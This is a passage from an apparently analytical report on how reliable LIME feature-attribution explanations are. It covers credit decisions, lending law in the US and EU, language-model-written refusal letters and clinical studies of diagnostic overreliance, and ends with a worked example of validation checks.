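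In the first row, 92.7% of LIME's lists included no feature that would have won approval on its own. No such feature existed for 59% of the refused applicants, so part of this failure was unavoidable. But LIME listed one for fewer than one in five of the other 41%.

These figures measure how useful the lists are to applicants, not how faithful they are to the model. If a model refused someone because of her age, LIME's list should include age, even though she can't change it. The last column shows that removing features nobody can change makes the lists considerably more useful, though many still fail.

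Some people can't win approval whatever they do. In the home equity data, this was true of 22.2% of those the logistic regression refused and 53.1% of those XGBoost refused. Cheon and colleagues show how this can happen with a model that uses only savings and whether someone is 60 or over. If most people aged 60 or over in the training data failed to repay, whatever their savings, the most accurate model refuses everyone in that age group. A refusal letter that mentioned savings would wrongly suggest to a 65-year-old that saving more could get her approved.

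Naming the right feature may not be enough either. When the researchers used the original numbers from Give Me Some Credit instead of broad categories, they found an applicant who was using 99% of her available credit. The model would approve her if she cut this to 66%, but not if she cut it to 55%. Another applicant, with a monthly income of 4,100, could get a loan only by earning at least 581 less. Fewer than 7% of the explanations named even one feature that had to change in the direction most people would expect and that would reliably help once it passed some threshold.

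### An investor trades on noise

Suppose an investor buys loans with the same payoffs as before from a pool in which 12% of borrowers default. A loan chosen at random earns £160 on average. If he chose loans using a feature that really identified borrowers with an 8% risk of default, he would earn an average of £440 per loan. If the feature doesn't predict default, he still earns an average of £160, so over 100 loans he would expect to earn £28,000 more than he does. If he also paid an extra £200 for each loan because of the feature, he would lose an average of £40 per loan.

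In the stock market, trading on a useless feature earns about the same as trading at random, before costs. An investor who replaces all the shares in a £1 million portfolio every month, at 0.1% to sell and 0.1% to buy, would pay about £24,000 a year in trading costs with no benefit.

LIME can contribute to this by ranking features wrongly, as Hall's noise feature and the Bank Underground simulation suggest. But a faithful list can be just as costly if the model has fitted noise, because LIME will correctly report that noise. Anyone who tests 20 useless features at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance that at least one will appear to work. Even a surrogate with an $R^2$ of 1 wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the $R^2$ compares the surrogate with the model, not with the market. The investor can find out only by testing the feature on returns that weren't used to build the model.

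The evidence for this route is weaker than for loan officers or applicants. In the investment game, participants lent small sums to individual borrowers, and none of the studies discussed so far recorded what investors earned by trading on LIME's lists.

### No documented loss

None of these studies or the official documents on credit decisions discussed below traces an actual loss by a lender, borrower or investor to a LIME explanation. Such losses would be hard to detect, so the lack of documented cases doesn't show that they are rare. A lender that wrongly refuses someone never sees the repayments she would have made. When a borrower defaults, the lender's records may show the score and the decision but not which explanation the loan officer saw or how he interpreted it. Even if the records included this, someone would still have to work out what he would have decided without the explanation.

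### Why the listed reason matters in US law

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice that gives the main reasons or tells her she can ask for them. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. A false attribution in the notice could therefore break the first requirement, and leaving out a shortcut that was a principal reason could break the second. The lender must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repayment, so it couldn't replace "referral partner" with something that sounds more sensible.

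The commentary doesn't require any particular method of choosing reasons. It accepts two, which both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for those who only just passed. A lender may use another method if it gives substantially similar results. LIME might well do so for a traditional scorecard, which adds up points for each factor. A model with interactions between factors has no separate score for each one, so it is much less clear what LIME's results should resemble.

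The rules also cover decisions that combine a model with an officer's judgement. If the model passes an applicant and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If an officer refuses an applicant because LIME listed the referral partner, the partner becomes a real reason for the refusal, even if the model never used it.

An accurate notice can still be unhelpful. The commentary suggests that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help, and it allows a lender to write "length of residence" without saying whether the period was too short. So the applicant who needed a lower income could receive a notice that mentioned her income without saying it was too high, and she would naturally try to earn more.

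The duty to give accurate reasons still applies in December 2026, but the CFPB has withdrawn some of its guidance on how to meet it. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists two circulars on adverse-action notices, one about decisions based on complex algorithms and the other about sample forms. The agency withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* notes that the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* points out that the notice of withdrawal doesn't dispute the content of any of the documents.

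The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summarises a more recent rule, issued on 22 April 2026, which removes liability under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act for practices that are neutral on their face but disadvantage a protected group. The rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants and restricts special credit programmes. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* gives 21 July 2026 as the rule's effective date. None of these changes concerns the reasons in adverse-action notices, but if a model uses rent records as an unintended proxy for race, a refused applicant now has less chance of challenging the effect under the Act.

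Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027, Colorado will require banks to disclose their use of AI in decisions that affect customers. A bank that uses AI to refuse a loan will also have to show the customer all the data the AI used and let her correct mistakes. That could help someone whose income was recorded wrongly, but a complete list of data wouldn't tell her which items affected the decision. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state's newly adopted rules also cover loan servicing and debt collection.

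### Rights to an explanation in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to information about automated decisions. *Explaining Explainability* (Bauer, Gill and colleagues, 2025) describes the leading case, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract because of a poor credit score from Dun & Bradstreet. She later obtained a score that showed very good credit, but Dun & Bradstreet cited trade secrets and wouldn't explain the first one. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles used to reach the result, and that trade secrecy was not an absolute defence.

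Bauer, Gill and colleagues think the court meant a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her what would have led to a different score. LIME's weights are a poor basis for one because they describe an average effect over many artificial applicants. Cheon and colleagues also found that changing the listed features would rarely change the decision.

Two newer laws add to this right. The Consumer Credit Directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of an automated assessment of their creditworthiness, including its logic and risks, and to a human review. The EU adopted the directive in 2023 and told member states to apply its rules from 20 November 2026. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of a decision, if the decision significantly affects them and the system is classed as high-risk. High-risk systems include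 those that assess individuals' creditworthiness.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 would apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for credit scoring. The date when applicants can rely on Article 86 in practice therefore depends on the amended timetable, which doesn't affect the GDPR ruling.

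None of these laws requires LIME or any other particular method. In both the United States and the EU, a lender that uses LIME is still responsible for the explanation's accuracy.

### When a language model writes the letter

A list of weights is hard for an applicant to read, so researchers have begun using language models to turn these attributions into written explanations. This adds another step where the explanation can go wrong.

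Pratama and Tseng built such a system. It rescaled the SHAP and LIME attributions for each application, averaged them and gave the four largest to Phi-2, a small language model from Microsoft. The prompt included the direction of each effect and an instruction to explain the risk in two or three sentences. The researchers then closely checked the explanation for one applicant, a 34-year-old tenant who earned $92,000 and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The credit model estimated the risk of default at 94%.

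| Factor | Effect according to the attributions | What the language model wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Loan amount | Raises risk, by far the largest effect | Not mentioned |
| Renting a home | Raises risk | Raises risk |
| Business venture | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Income | Lowers risk | Raises risk |
| Age | Lowers risk slightly | Raises risk |

The explanation was fluent, but it reversed the direction of three of the four factors it named and left out the most important one. Age was not among the four factors supplied. Pratama and Tseng suggest that the model relied on general assumptions about credit, such as that business ventures are risky. They didn't test this, and an assumption that high income is bad for credit would be odd.

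A US notice could have listed "income" without giving a direction, which would have avoided the error that full sentences made possible. A loan officer might not have noticed the mistake from experience. SHAP gave income its more common direction for only 53 of 100 applicants, so the direction for a particular applicant was hard to guess reliably.

This was one case with a small model from 2023, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often. Geng and colleagues tested three stronger models (GPT-4-turbo, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash). They gave each model a ranking of credit factors from SHAP or a logistic regression and asked it to return the ranking in a fixed format. In 3,000 attempts, the only error was changing a feature about delinquencies in the past two years to one about the past two months. But the models had to return only feature names, without directions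 of effect or sentences, so the test couldn't have detected the kind of mistake Pratama and Tseng found.

The same models did badly when they had to choose the factors themselves. Geng and colleagues gave them an applicant's data and the predicted risk and asked for the four most important of 24 features. Without examples, an average of 6% to 23% of the chosen features matched the reference ranking, depending on the language model and the credit model. Choosing four features at random would match about 17%. With two worked examples, the averages rose to between 18% and 52%. Newer language models would face the same difficulty, because an applicant's data and a single prediction don't show how the credit model works.

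A write-up that reports attributions accurately is still only as good as those attributions. In Pratama and Tseng's system, the SHAP and LIME rankings shared eight of their top ten features overall, but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owned a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Averaging such different rankings can produce an order that neither method supports. On average, the four factors passed to the language model accounted for only 72% of the total attribution.

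Pratama and Tseng recommend that a program check every explanation before anyone sees it. The program would confirm that each factor named was among those supplied, that its direction was right and that the largest factor appeared. If the text failed, the lender would send a standard template instead. These checks would have stopped the faulty explanation, but they compare the text only with the attributions. If LIME had wrongly listed the referral partner, a letter that repeated the error would pass all three checks.

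## Wrong explanations in diagnosis

Unlike a refused loan applicant, who reads an explanation after the lender has decided, a doctor usually reads one before making a diagnosis, so a misleading list can change the diagnosis. But there is little evidence on LIME. The study described first gave LIME's lists to only eight practising clinicians. The larger trials used heat maps, similar images or written explanations, so their results apply to LIME only by analogy.

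### Eight clinicians and ten synthetic patients

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which regulates diagnostic AI as a medical device, convened a working group of regulators, clinicians and data scientists. Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices*, report on the group's workshops and a pilot study. The data scientists trained three models to predict heart attacks from the records of 10,000 synthetic patients. The records had 22 variables, such as age, smoking and chronic conditions, and were designed to resemble real ones from general practice.

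The data scientists used LIME to explain the neural network, which was the weakest of the three models. Sensitivity is the share of high-risk patients a model identifies as high-risk, specificity is the share of low-risk patients it identifies as low-risk, and precision is the share of its high-risk predictions that are correct.

| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
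| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Neural network | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.80 |

On these figures, a hospital would have no reason to choose the network. Logistic regression did at least as well on every measure, and anyone can read its coefficients without LIME. The regulators in the workshops also preferred simpler models when they performed comparably.

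In the pilot, eight clinicians from outside the working group assessed ten patients. The patients were chosen so that the network was right about four high-risk and four low-risk patients and wrong about one of each. For each patient, the clinicians first gave their own diagnosis and their main reasons. They then saw the network's answer, its confidence and the explanation, and could change their minds.

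Alattal and colleagues counted the group's diagnosis as high-risk if at least half of the clinicians chose high-risk. By that measure, the clinicians were initially right about all five high-risk patients but only one of the five low-risk patients. They disagreed with the network about six patients and switched to its answer for five of them. The paper describes one switch from a right answer to a wrong one, which implies that the other four were corrections and that the group went from six correct diagnoses to nine. All eight clinicians said the explanations made them more confident, particularly when the reasons matched what they already knew.

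The improvement can't be credited to LIME, because no group saw the prediction without the explanation. The clinicians may have just copied the prediction, which was usually right. Counting by majority also hides how many people changed their minds. If four of the eight chose high-risk at first, one of them switching was enough to change the group's diagnosis.

The evidence of overreliance is even weaker. The network was wrong about two patients whom the clinicians had diagnosed correctly, and the clinicians switched to its diagnosis for one of them. One out of two is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 99%. Even counting each clinician separately, there were only 16 decisions with wrong advice. To detect a fall in overreliance from 50% to 40%, a study would need about 385 such decisions in each of two groups, and more if each clinician made several of them. The regulators saw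 the one wrong switch as a possible sign of automation bias, which is a good reason to run a larger study to estimate how often it happens.

The choice of patients also made the network's flags look more reliable than they were. In the pilot, four of its five high-risk flags were right, compared with 43% in the test data. A clinician could therefore learn from these ten patients to trust the flags too much.

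### A confident false alarm with sensible reasons

In the workshops, the data scientists showed the working group two high-risk predictions that the network had made with 97% confidence, one right and one wrong. For the wrong one, LIME listed reasons including an age over 75, a history of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), kidney disease, a stroke and a weight above 91.8 kg. The group considered these reasons clinically valid, but according to the records this patient had not had a heart attack.

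LIME may well have described the network correctly. All of these factors can raise a person's risk, yet many people who have them never have a heart attack. A doctor checking the list for a shortcut or an odd feature would have found nothing wrong. The network's precision was a better warning, because fewer than half of its high-risk flags were right. A confidence of 97% should therefore have looked suspicious until someone checked how often such confident predictions came true.

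The regulators suggested that some apparent false alarms might be patients who had a heart attack after their records ended. That can happen with real patients, but nobody can follow up a synthetic patient to check.

The group was more worried about the opposite mistake, a confident prediction that a high-risk patient is safe. The pilot included one high-risk patient whom the network missed. The patient had diabetes and erectile dysfunction and was slightly overweight, but the network gave more weight to the absence of angina, atrial fibrillation and kidney disease. Those are sensible reasons too, and this seems to be the patient for whom the clinicians abandoned a correct diagnosis.

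Clinicians in the workshops also complained that LIME's charts, which the data scientists had thought were simple, were hard to interpret and would take too long to read in a busy clinic. A doctor without time to read the chart may look only at the prediction and the 97% beside it. The clinicians particularly wanted to know how a combination of features led to a diagnosis, which LIME's separate weights are badly suited to show. The eight clinicians in the pilot were more satisfied, but they had received a short briefing on how to read the output.

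Alattal and colleagues also compared LIME's top three features with those the clinicians had named. For one high-risk patient, LIME listed diabetes, angina and weight. Five of the eight clinicians had named diabetes, six angina and two weight. The regulators took this kind of agreement as a sign that the network had identified important clinical indicators, but it shows only that LIME's lists were plausible, not that they were faithful to the network. The researchers ran LIME ten times for each patient and included any feature that reached the top three at least once, which made agreement more likely.

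### A biased model with its bias on display

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a much larger trial, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, that tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. A model rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map on the chest X-ray showing which areas the model had relied on, but none saw a LIME list of features.

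Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it. Three of the six predictions came from a standard model and three from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers measured accuracy as the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments, according to The Hospitalist. Without AI, accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

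| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps reduced the harm from the biased models by 2.3 points (the table's figures are rounded), but the difference was not significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit. But even a 7.2-point improvement would leave clinicians about four points less accurate than they were without AI.

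As a rough estimate from the averages, clinicians shown only the model's predictions would be better off without it if it was biased for more than about a fifth of patients. If they were also shown heat maps, the limit would be about a third.

The explanations in this trial did reveal the shortcut. For patients over 80, heat maps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, which is common in old age. Michigan Engineering describes a patient without pneumonia for whom the model clearly highlighted features outside the lungs, yet some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

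One likely reason is that a heat map shows which areas of an image influenced the model, but not which features in those areas mattered. A bright area over a rib could indicate bone density, a mark on the image or nothing in particular. Sarah Jabbour, the trial's first author, said that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating as well as the explanation itself. A LIME list could include "aged 80 or over", which would be easier to understand, but a doctor might find that reasonable because pneumonia is more common in old people. The trial doesn't show whether a list in words would have worked better.

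### Laypeople and doctors diagnosing skin conditions

In the more recent *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), wrong advice hardly affected the doctors, which seems to contradict the JAMA trial. The study consisted of two experiments, one with 623 laypeople and the other with 153 primary care doctors. Nature Medicine published it on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, but the figures below come from the December 2025 preprint.

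In one study, laypeople each looked at 12 photographs of moles and decided whether each mole was harmless or a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of them. One group saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. The others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. The study did not test LIME. Overall, AI help raised accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%, but the effect depended heavily on whether the AI was right.

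| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations made people follow the AI more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. Overall accuracy still rose because the AI was right five times out of six. If the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time, the same effects would have made written explanations worse than no explanation.

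A separate model made the predictions, and GPT-4V wrote reasons to support them. In one case, the model mistook a harmless mole for a melanoma, and the explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. That sounds convincing to someone who doesn't know that harmless moles can be uneven too. Participants trusted the written explanations even when dermatologists had rated them as poor. Zewe also reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

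The doctors had a much harder task. They saw photographs of skin conditions and typed their three most likely diagnoses. Their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI help raised this by 21.5 points. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, whatever explanation they saw. The prediction alone helped them most and the written explanation least, though this difference was not significant.

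Xu told Zewe that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, while a layperson may use the explanation to form an opinion. Xu and colleagues' study offers some support for this, since 320 medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did on the same task.

However, the doctors may have been less resistant than they seem. Copying a wrong answer doesn't lower the accuracy of someone who would have been wrong anyway. The doctors' accuracy started at about 11.5%, so it had little room to fall, while the laypeople's started at about 70%.

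The same problem affects the study's measure of deference. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they misdiagnosed every case that the AI got wrong. Suppose a doctor ignores the AI and has an 11.5% chance of diagnosing each case correctly. If the AI is wrong about two cases, she has a 78% chance of missing both and being counted as deferential. This also makes it less surprising that the deferential participants had been less accurate before they saw the AI's advice.

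### Why the two studies disagree

The difference in starting accuracy may explain much of the disagreement. Clinicians in the JAMA trial were right 73.0% of the time without AI, so bad advice could turn many correct answers into wrong ones. To find out whether primary care doctors really resist wrong advice, researchers would need to test them on cases they can usually diagnose.

The models also made different kinds of mistakes. The biased model in the JAMA trial suggested pneumonia for old people with respiratory failure, which any doctor would already be considering. A wrong skin diagnosis may be easier to reject, because the doctor can compare it with the photograph. Zewe reports that people did much better than the AI when a patient had unusual symptoms or the image contained something unrelated. Mistakes were also more frequent in the JAMA trial, where biased models produced half of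 the predictions, than in the skin study, where the AI was wrong about a fifth of the time.

Timing may have mattered too. The JAMA clinicians received the model's rating as part of the case, while about half of the participants in the skin study made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Among doctors who got written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Among laypeople, the average increase was 8.4 points, which was not significant. But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group, so the evidence that timing explains the disagreement is weak.

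Medical training may not protect doctors from wrong explanations. In Bergomi and colleagues' study, for example, the clinicians accepted most of the incorrect predictions they saw.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

If a doctor does better with a prediction and an explanation than with neither, the prediction may account for all of the improvement. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. One of the studies they discuss measured the two effects separately. Its 35 neurosurgeons were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map from SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. The prediction added 5.2 points and the heat map a further 0.8,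 which was not significant.

Ud Din and colleagues also discuss a study that compared LIME with counterfactual images, which are versions of a picture altered so that the model gives a different answer. Participants understood the model better with the counterfactual images. However, the 118 participants were not medical experts, and understanding a model better may not lead to better diagnoses.

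Across the 51 studies, Ud Din and colleagues found that methods like LIME, which assign importance to features or areas, often improved clinicians' opinions of the AI but had a less clear effect on decisions. Examples and explanations based on medical concepts had more promising results. For instance, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested a system that explains its answers with text and highlighted regions. Dermatologists trusted it more than a conventional AI and were more confident in their diagnoses, though greater confidence is only useful if it rises more for right answers than for wrong ones.

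The review automatically rates any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. It covers only medical imaging, but by the same standard the UK pilot, which had eight clinicians, would get the same rating however well it was designed.

A study of strep throat found a much larger benefit, but probably not because of the explanations. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), Gomez, Smith and colleagues recruited 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely. Each first assessed four patients using the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms, and then four more using a mock-up of an AI. The researchers wrote the AI's answers and made all of them correct. The AI came with one of three additions: statistics about its accuracy, bars showing how much features such as redness and pus contributed, or similar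 cases.

| Support | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| AI with accuracy statistics | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| AI with feature bars | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| AI with similar cases | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.76 |

The Centor score was a weak baseline. Even for patients who had strep throat, it gave a likelihood of only 11–17%, which a clinician could reasonably read as "probably not strep", while the AI labelled these patients "positive". Because the AI was always right, agreeing with it always meant being correct, so the study couldn't measure overreliance.

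Of the three AI versions, clinicians were least accurate with the one that showed feature bars, which resemble LIME's charts. They were significantly less accurate than with similar cases, but not significantly less accurate than with accuracy statistics, which don't explain individual predictions. Clinicians who saw the bars rejected 37% of the correct advice. They also recommended a confirmatory test for 51% of the patients without strep throat, compared with 30% when using the Centor score. A patient seen remotely would have to travel for that test.

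### Shuffled reasons for an insulin dose

Most of these experiments vary whether the model is right. To measure the harm from false attributions, researchers need to keep the model's recommendation the same and give false reasons for it. He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tried this on a small scale in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. Their system recommends insulin doses and has been in use at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai since December 2022. Clinicians can click a button to see the ten most important factors behind a recommendation.

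The explanations use an extension of Shapley values rather than LIME. The extension also measures how pairs of features interact, and added rules keep the reasons consistent with medical knowledge. In the main experiment, eight clinicians chose doses for patients from 40 past records, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with its explanation as well. The researchers compared the clinicians' choices with those of an expert panel.

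| Help | Average error (units of insulin) | Confidence out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| AI's dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| AI's dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

Clinicians did significantly better with both the dose and the explanation than with no help, but the explanation itself did not significantly improve their accuracy. The improvement was concentrated among the four junior clinicians.

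For ten cases, the researchers then replaced the real explanations with false ones without telling the clinicians. They shuffled the contributions among the features and asked experts to check that none of the resulting reasons could be valid, even in a rare case. The explanations became less helpful and sometimes harmful, and junior clinicians were particularly vulnerable.

This experiment tests false attributions more directly than the JAMA trial does, because the reasons were wrong even if the recommended dose was right. But its score for benefit combined accuracy and confidence, so a clinician who became less sure after seeing nonsensical reasons would lose points even if she still chose the right dose. The false reasons were also deliberately implausible. A false attribution from LIME might look sensible, so the experiment may understate how easily such an error misleads people.

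### Written reasoning in radiology

Written explanations misled the laypeople in the skin study, but a trial with specialists had more encouraging results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. One group worked alone. The others got output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five ranked diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

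| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% for the first | +2.5 points (not significant) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

The last column shows that radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a single diagnosis. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's mistakes. Part of the gain may have come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step.

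The researchers tried to allow for this in two ways. When they adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the radiologists still did significantly better with step-by-step reasoning than with either other format. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant. That second test used fewer cases and left out those in which the format affected GPT-4's answer, so it may have missed a real effect.

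When GPT-4 gave a ranked list of diagnoses and the first diagnosis and its explanation were both wrong, 80% of the radiologists' answers matched that diagnosis. This is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one answer too early. Some of the radiologists might have made the same mistake without GPT-4, but the result suggests that showing people alternatives may not be enough to make them consider them.

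### From case descriptions to patients

All these studies measured how people respond to records, images or written cases. In the JAMA trial, each patient required three assessments, so a loss of 11.3 points means about one extra wrong answer for every three patients. The effect on patients would depend on which answer was wrong and what the doctor did next. Unnecessary antibiotics might do little harm, while missing heart failure could delay urgent treatment.

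On a ward, the doctor can examine the patient, order another test and change her mind the next day, which may correct some of these mistakes. But she may also be more tired than someone completing an online survey and have less time to question the model. Vignettes can't show which effect is larger. Gomez and colleagues asked clinicians what they would do next, which is closer to real consequences, but no patient took the extra tests. The system built by He and colleagues is already in use, but their experiment compared doses with an expert panel's recommendations rather than measuring patients' blood sugar.

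None of these studies measured whether wrong explanations, from LIME or any other method, harmed patients. Such harm would be difficult to detect even in a large trial. Suppose 5% of patients suffer a serious complication, misleading explanations change the treatment of one patient in 100, and one in ten of those patients has a complication as a result. The complication rate would rise from 5.0% to 5.1%. A trial would need about 750,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A hospital could learn more from a smaller study if it recorded each doctor's diagnosis and planned treatment before and after seeing the explanation, then had specialists review the cases in which the doctor changed her mind.

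## How to test an explanation before acting on it

In this invented example, a lender's model estimates an applicant's risk of default at 26%, above the lender's limit of 20%. LIME gives the largest weight to her postcode area (+0.08), followed by debt above 40% of her income (+0.05) and two late payments (+0.04). Only 2% of applicants live in that area, and nobody at the lender knows why it should matter. A validator can run seven checks before the lender acts on this explanation.

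### Does the surrogate fit the model?

The validator first reports local fidelity. With LIME's default of ten features, the weighted $R^2$ is 0.46 and the surrogate estimates the applicant's risk at 18%, so the list comes from an equation that would have approved her. The validator holds back the refusal letter and refits the surrogate with all 25 of the model's features. The $R^2$ rises to 0.81 and the risk estimate to 25%. Postcode area still ranks first, with a weight of +0.07, so the validator continues. If the fit had stayed poor, a small decision tree, which gives the reader logical conditions instead of weights, might have worked better than a linear equation. *bLIMEy* (Sokol, Santos-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) discusses this option.

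A low $R^2$ for LIME's surrogate model is a warning sign that its attributions may be false, but a high $R^2$ doesn't rule this out, because the surrogate may fit unrealistic samples well. The surrogate also can't reveal a shortcut that none of its features represents.

The average can also hide a poor fit close to the applicant. Burger fitted simple surrogates to a neural network around each of 50 cases where the network was almost undecided. The typical error was about 23 percentage points over the whole neighbourhood but 33 points in the region closest to each case, which contained only 4.3% of the samples. The validator should therefore score the surrogate separately on fresh samples that closely resemble the applicant.

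There is no natural cut-off for a good score. *ABLE* (2025) reports an $R^2$ of 0.83 for LIME on a credit dataset and between 0.66 and 0.85 for three of its variants. But each method's score comes from samples drawn in that method's own way, so even these figures are not strictly comparable.

### New samples and other kernel widths

Next, the validator runs LIME 20 times with different random samples. The postcode area comes first every time, while debt and late payments swap places in seven runs. The validator keeps the postcode area as the leading feature and treats the other two as tied. This check can detect instability from sampling, but not an error that LIME repeats in every run. Even when all 20 runs agree, the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14%.

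The validator then halves and doubles the kernel width. The postcode's weight is +0.09 with the narrow kernel, +0.07 with the default and +0.06 with the wide one. This is reassuring, because the weight grows as LIME concentrates on people like the applicant. If it had shrunk towards zero instead, the postcode might have mattered only for other kinds of applicants, and the lender should not have given it to her as the reason. If the sign had changed, the lender should not have reported a direction.

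Varying the width can therefore expose some false attributions as well as instability. It doesn't help when the problem has another cause. In the earlier example of two income fields that always matched, LIME gave the same misleading weights at every width.

### Retraining the model

For the fourth check, the validator retrains the model 20 times and explains the applicant's case each time. The postcode area ranks first in 12 of the explanations, and local house prices rank first in the other eight. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar check for medical models, using different random seeds and different subsets of the data.

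The original model may still have used the postcode, so this result doesn't show that the list is wrong. But it suggests that a model can use either feature in place of the other, so the validator decides to test them together. Even if all 20 models had agreed, that would not have shown that the postcode was safe to rely on, because every model can learn the same shortcut from the same data.

*Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compares three models that diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. Their predictions had correlations above 0.99, but their LIME explanations had correlations below 0.26. The paper concludes that the models relied on completely different parts of the image. That may be true, but LIME's explanations of a single image model can also vary from run to run, so a hospital that repeated this comparison should first measure that variation for each model.

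### Changing the postcode and running the model again

The most direct way to check a listed feature is to change it in the original application and query the model again. Cickovic and Serafino suggest such "what if" tests to move beyond attributions. The change has to be realistic, so a test that moves an applicant to a new address should also change the local house prices and the distance to the nearest branch.

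The validator finds 50 real applicants who have similar incomes, debts and payment histories but live in other areas. Copying only their postcodes into her application lowers the average estimate from 26% to 21%, which is still a refusal. Copying all three location fields lowers it to 16%, and the model approves 46 of the 50 versions, so her location did cause the refusal. The lender stops automatic refusals in the area and sends these applications to a loan officer while the validator checks whether location genuinely predicts default.

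This check catches false attributions and can also catch a missed shortcut, but only if someone thinks to change the right feature. It can fail when either of two features is enough to trigger a refusal. Zhou and colleagues point out that removing just one of them then has no effect, so that feature might wrongly appear irrelevant.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023), by the US research organisation FinRegLab, applied two tests of this kind to 3,000 rejected credit card applicants. The researchers collected the four main reasons for each rejection from several explanation tools. They first looked for other applicants with nearly the same values on those four features. If the features explained the rejection, the model should have rejected these applicants too. The researchers then changed the four features, in a favourable direction where possible, and recorded the model's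 new estimate. The table shows averages for complex models.

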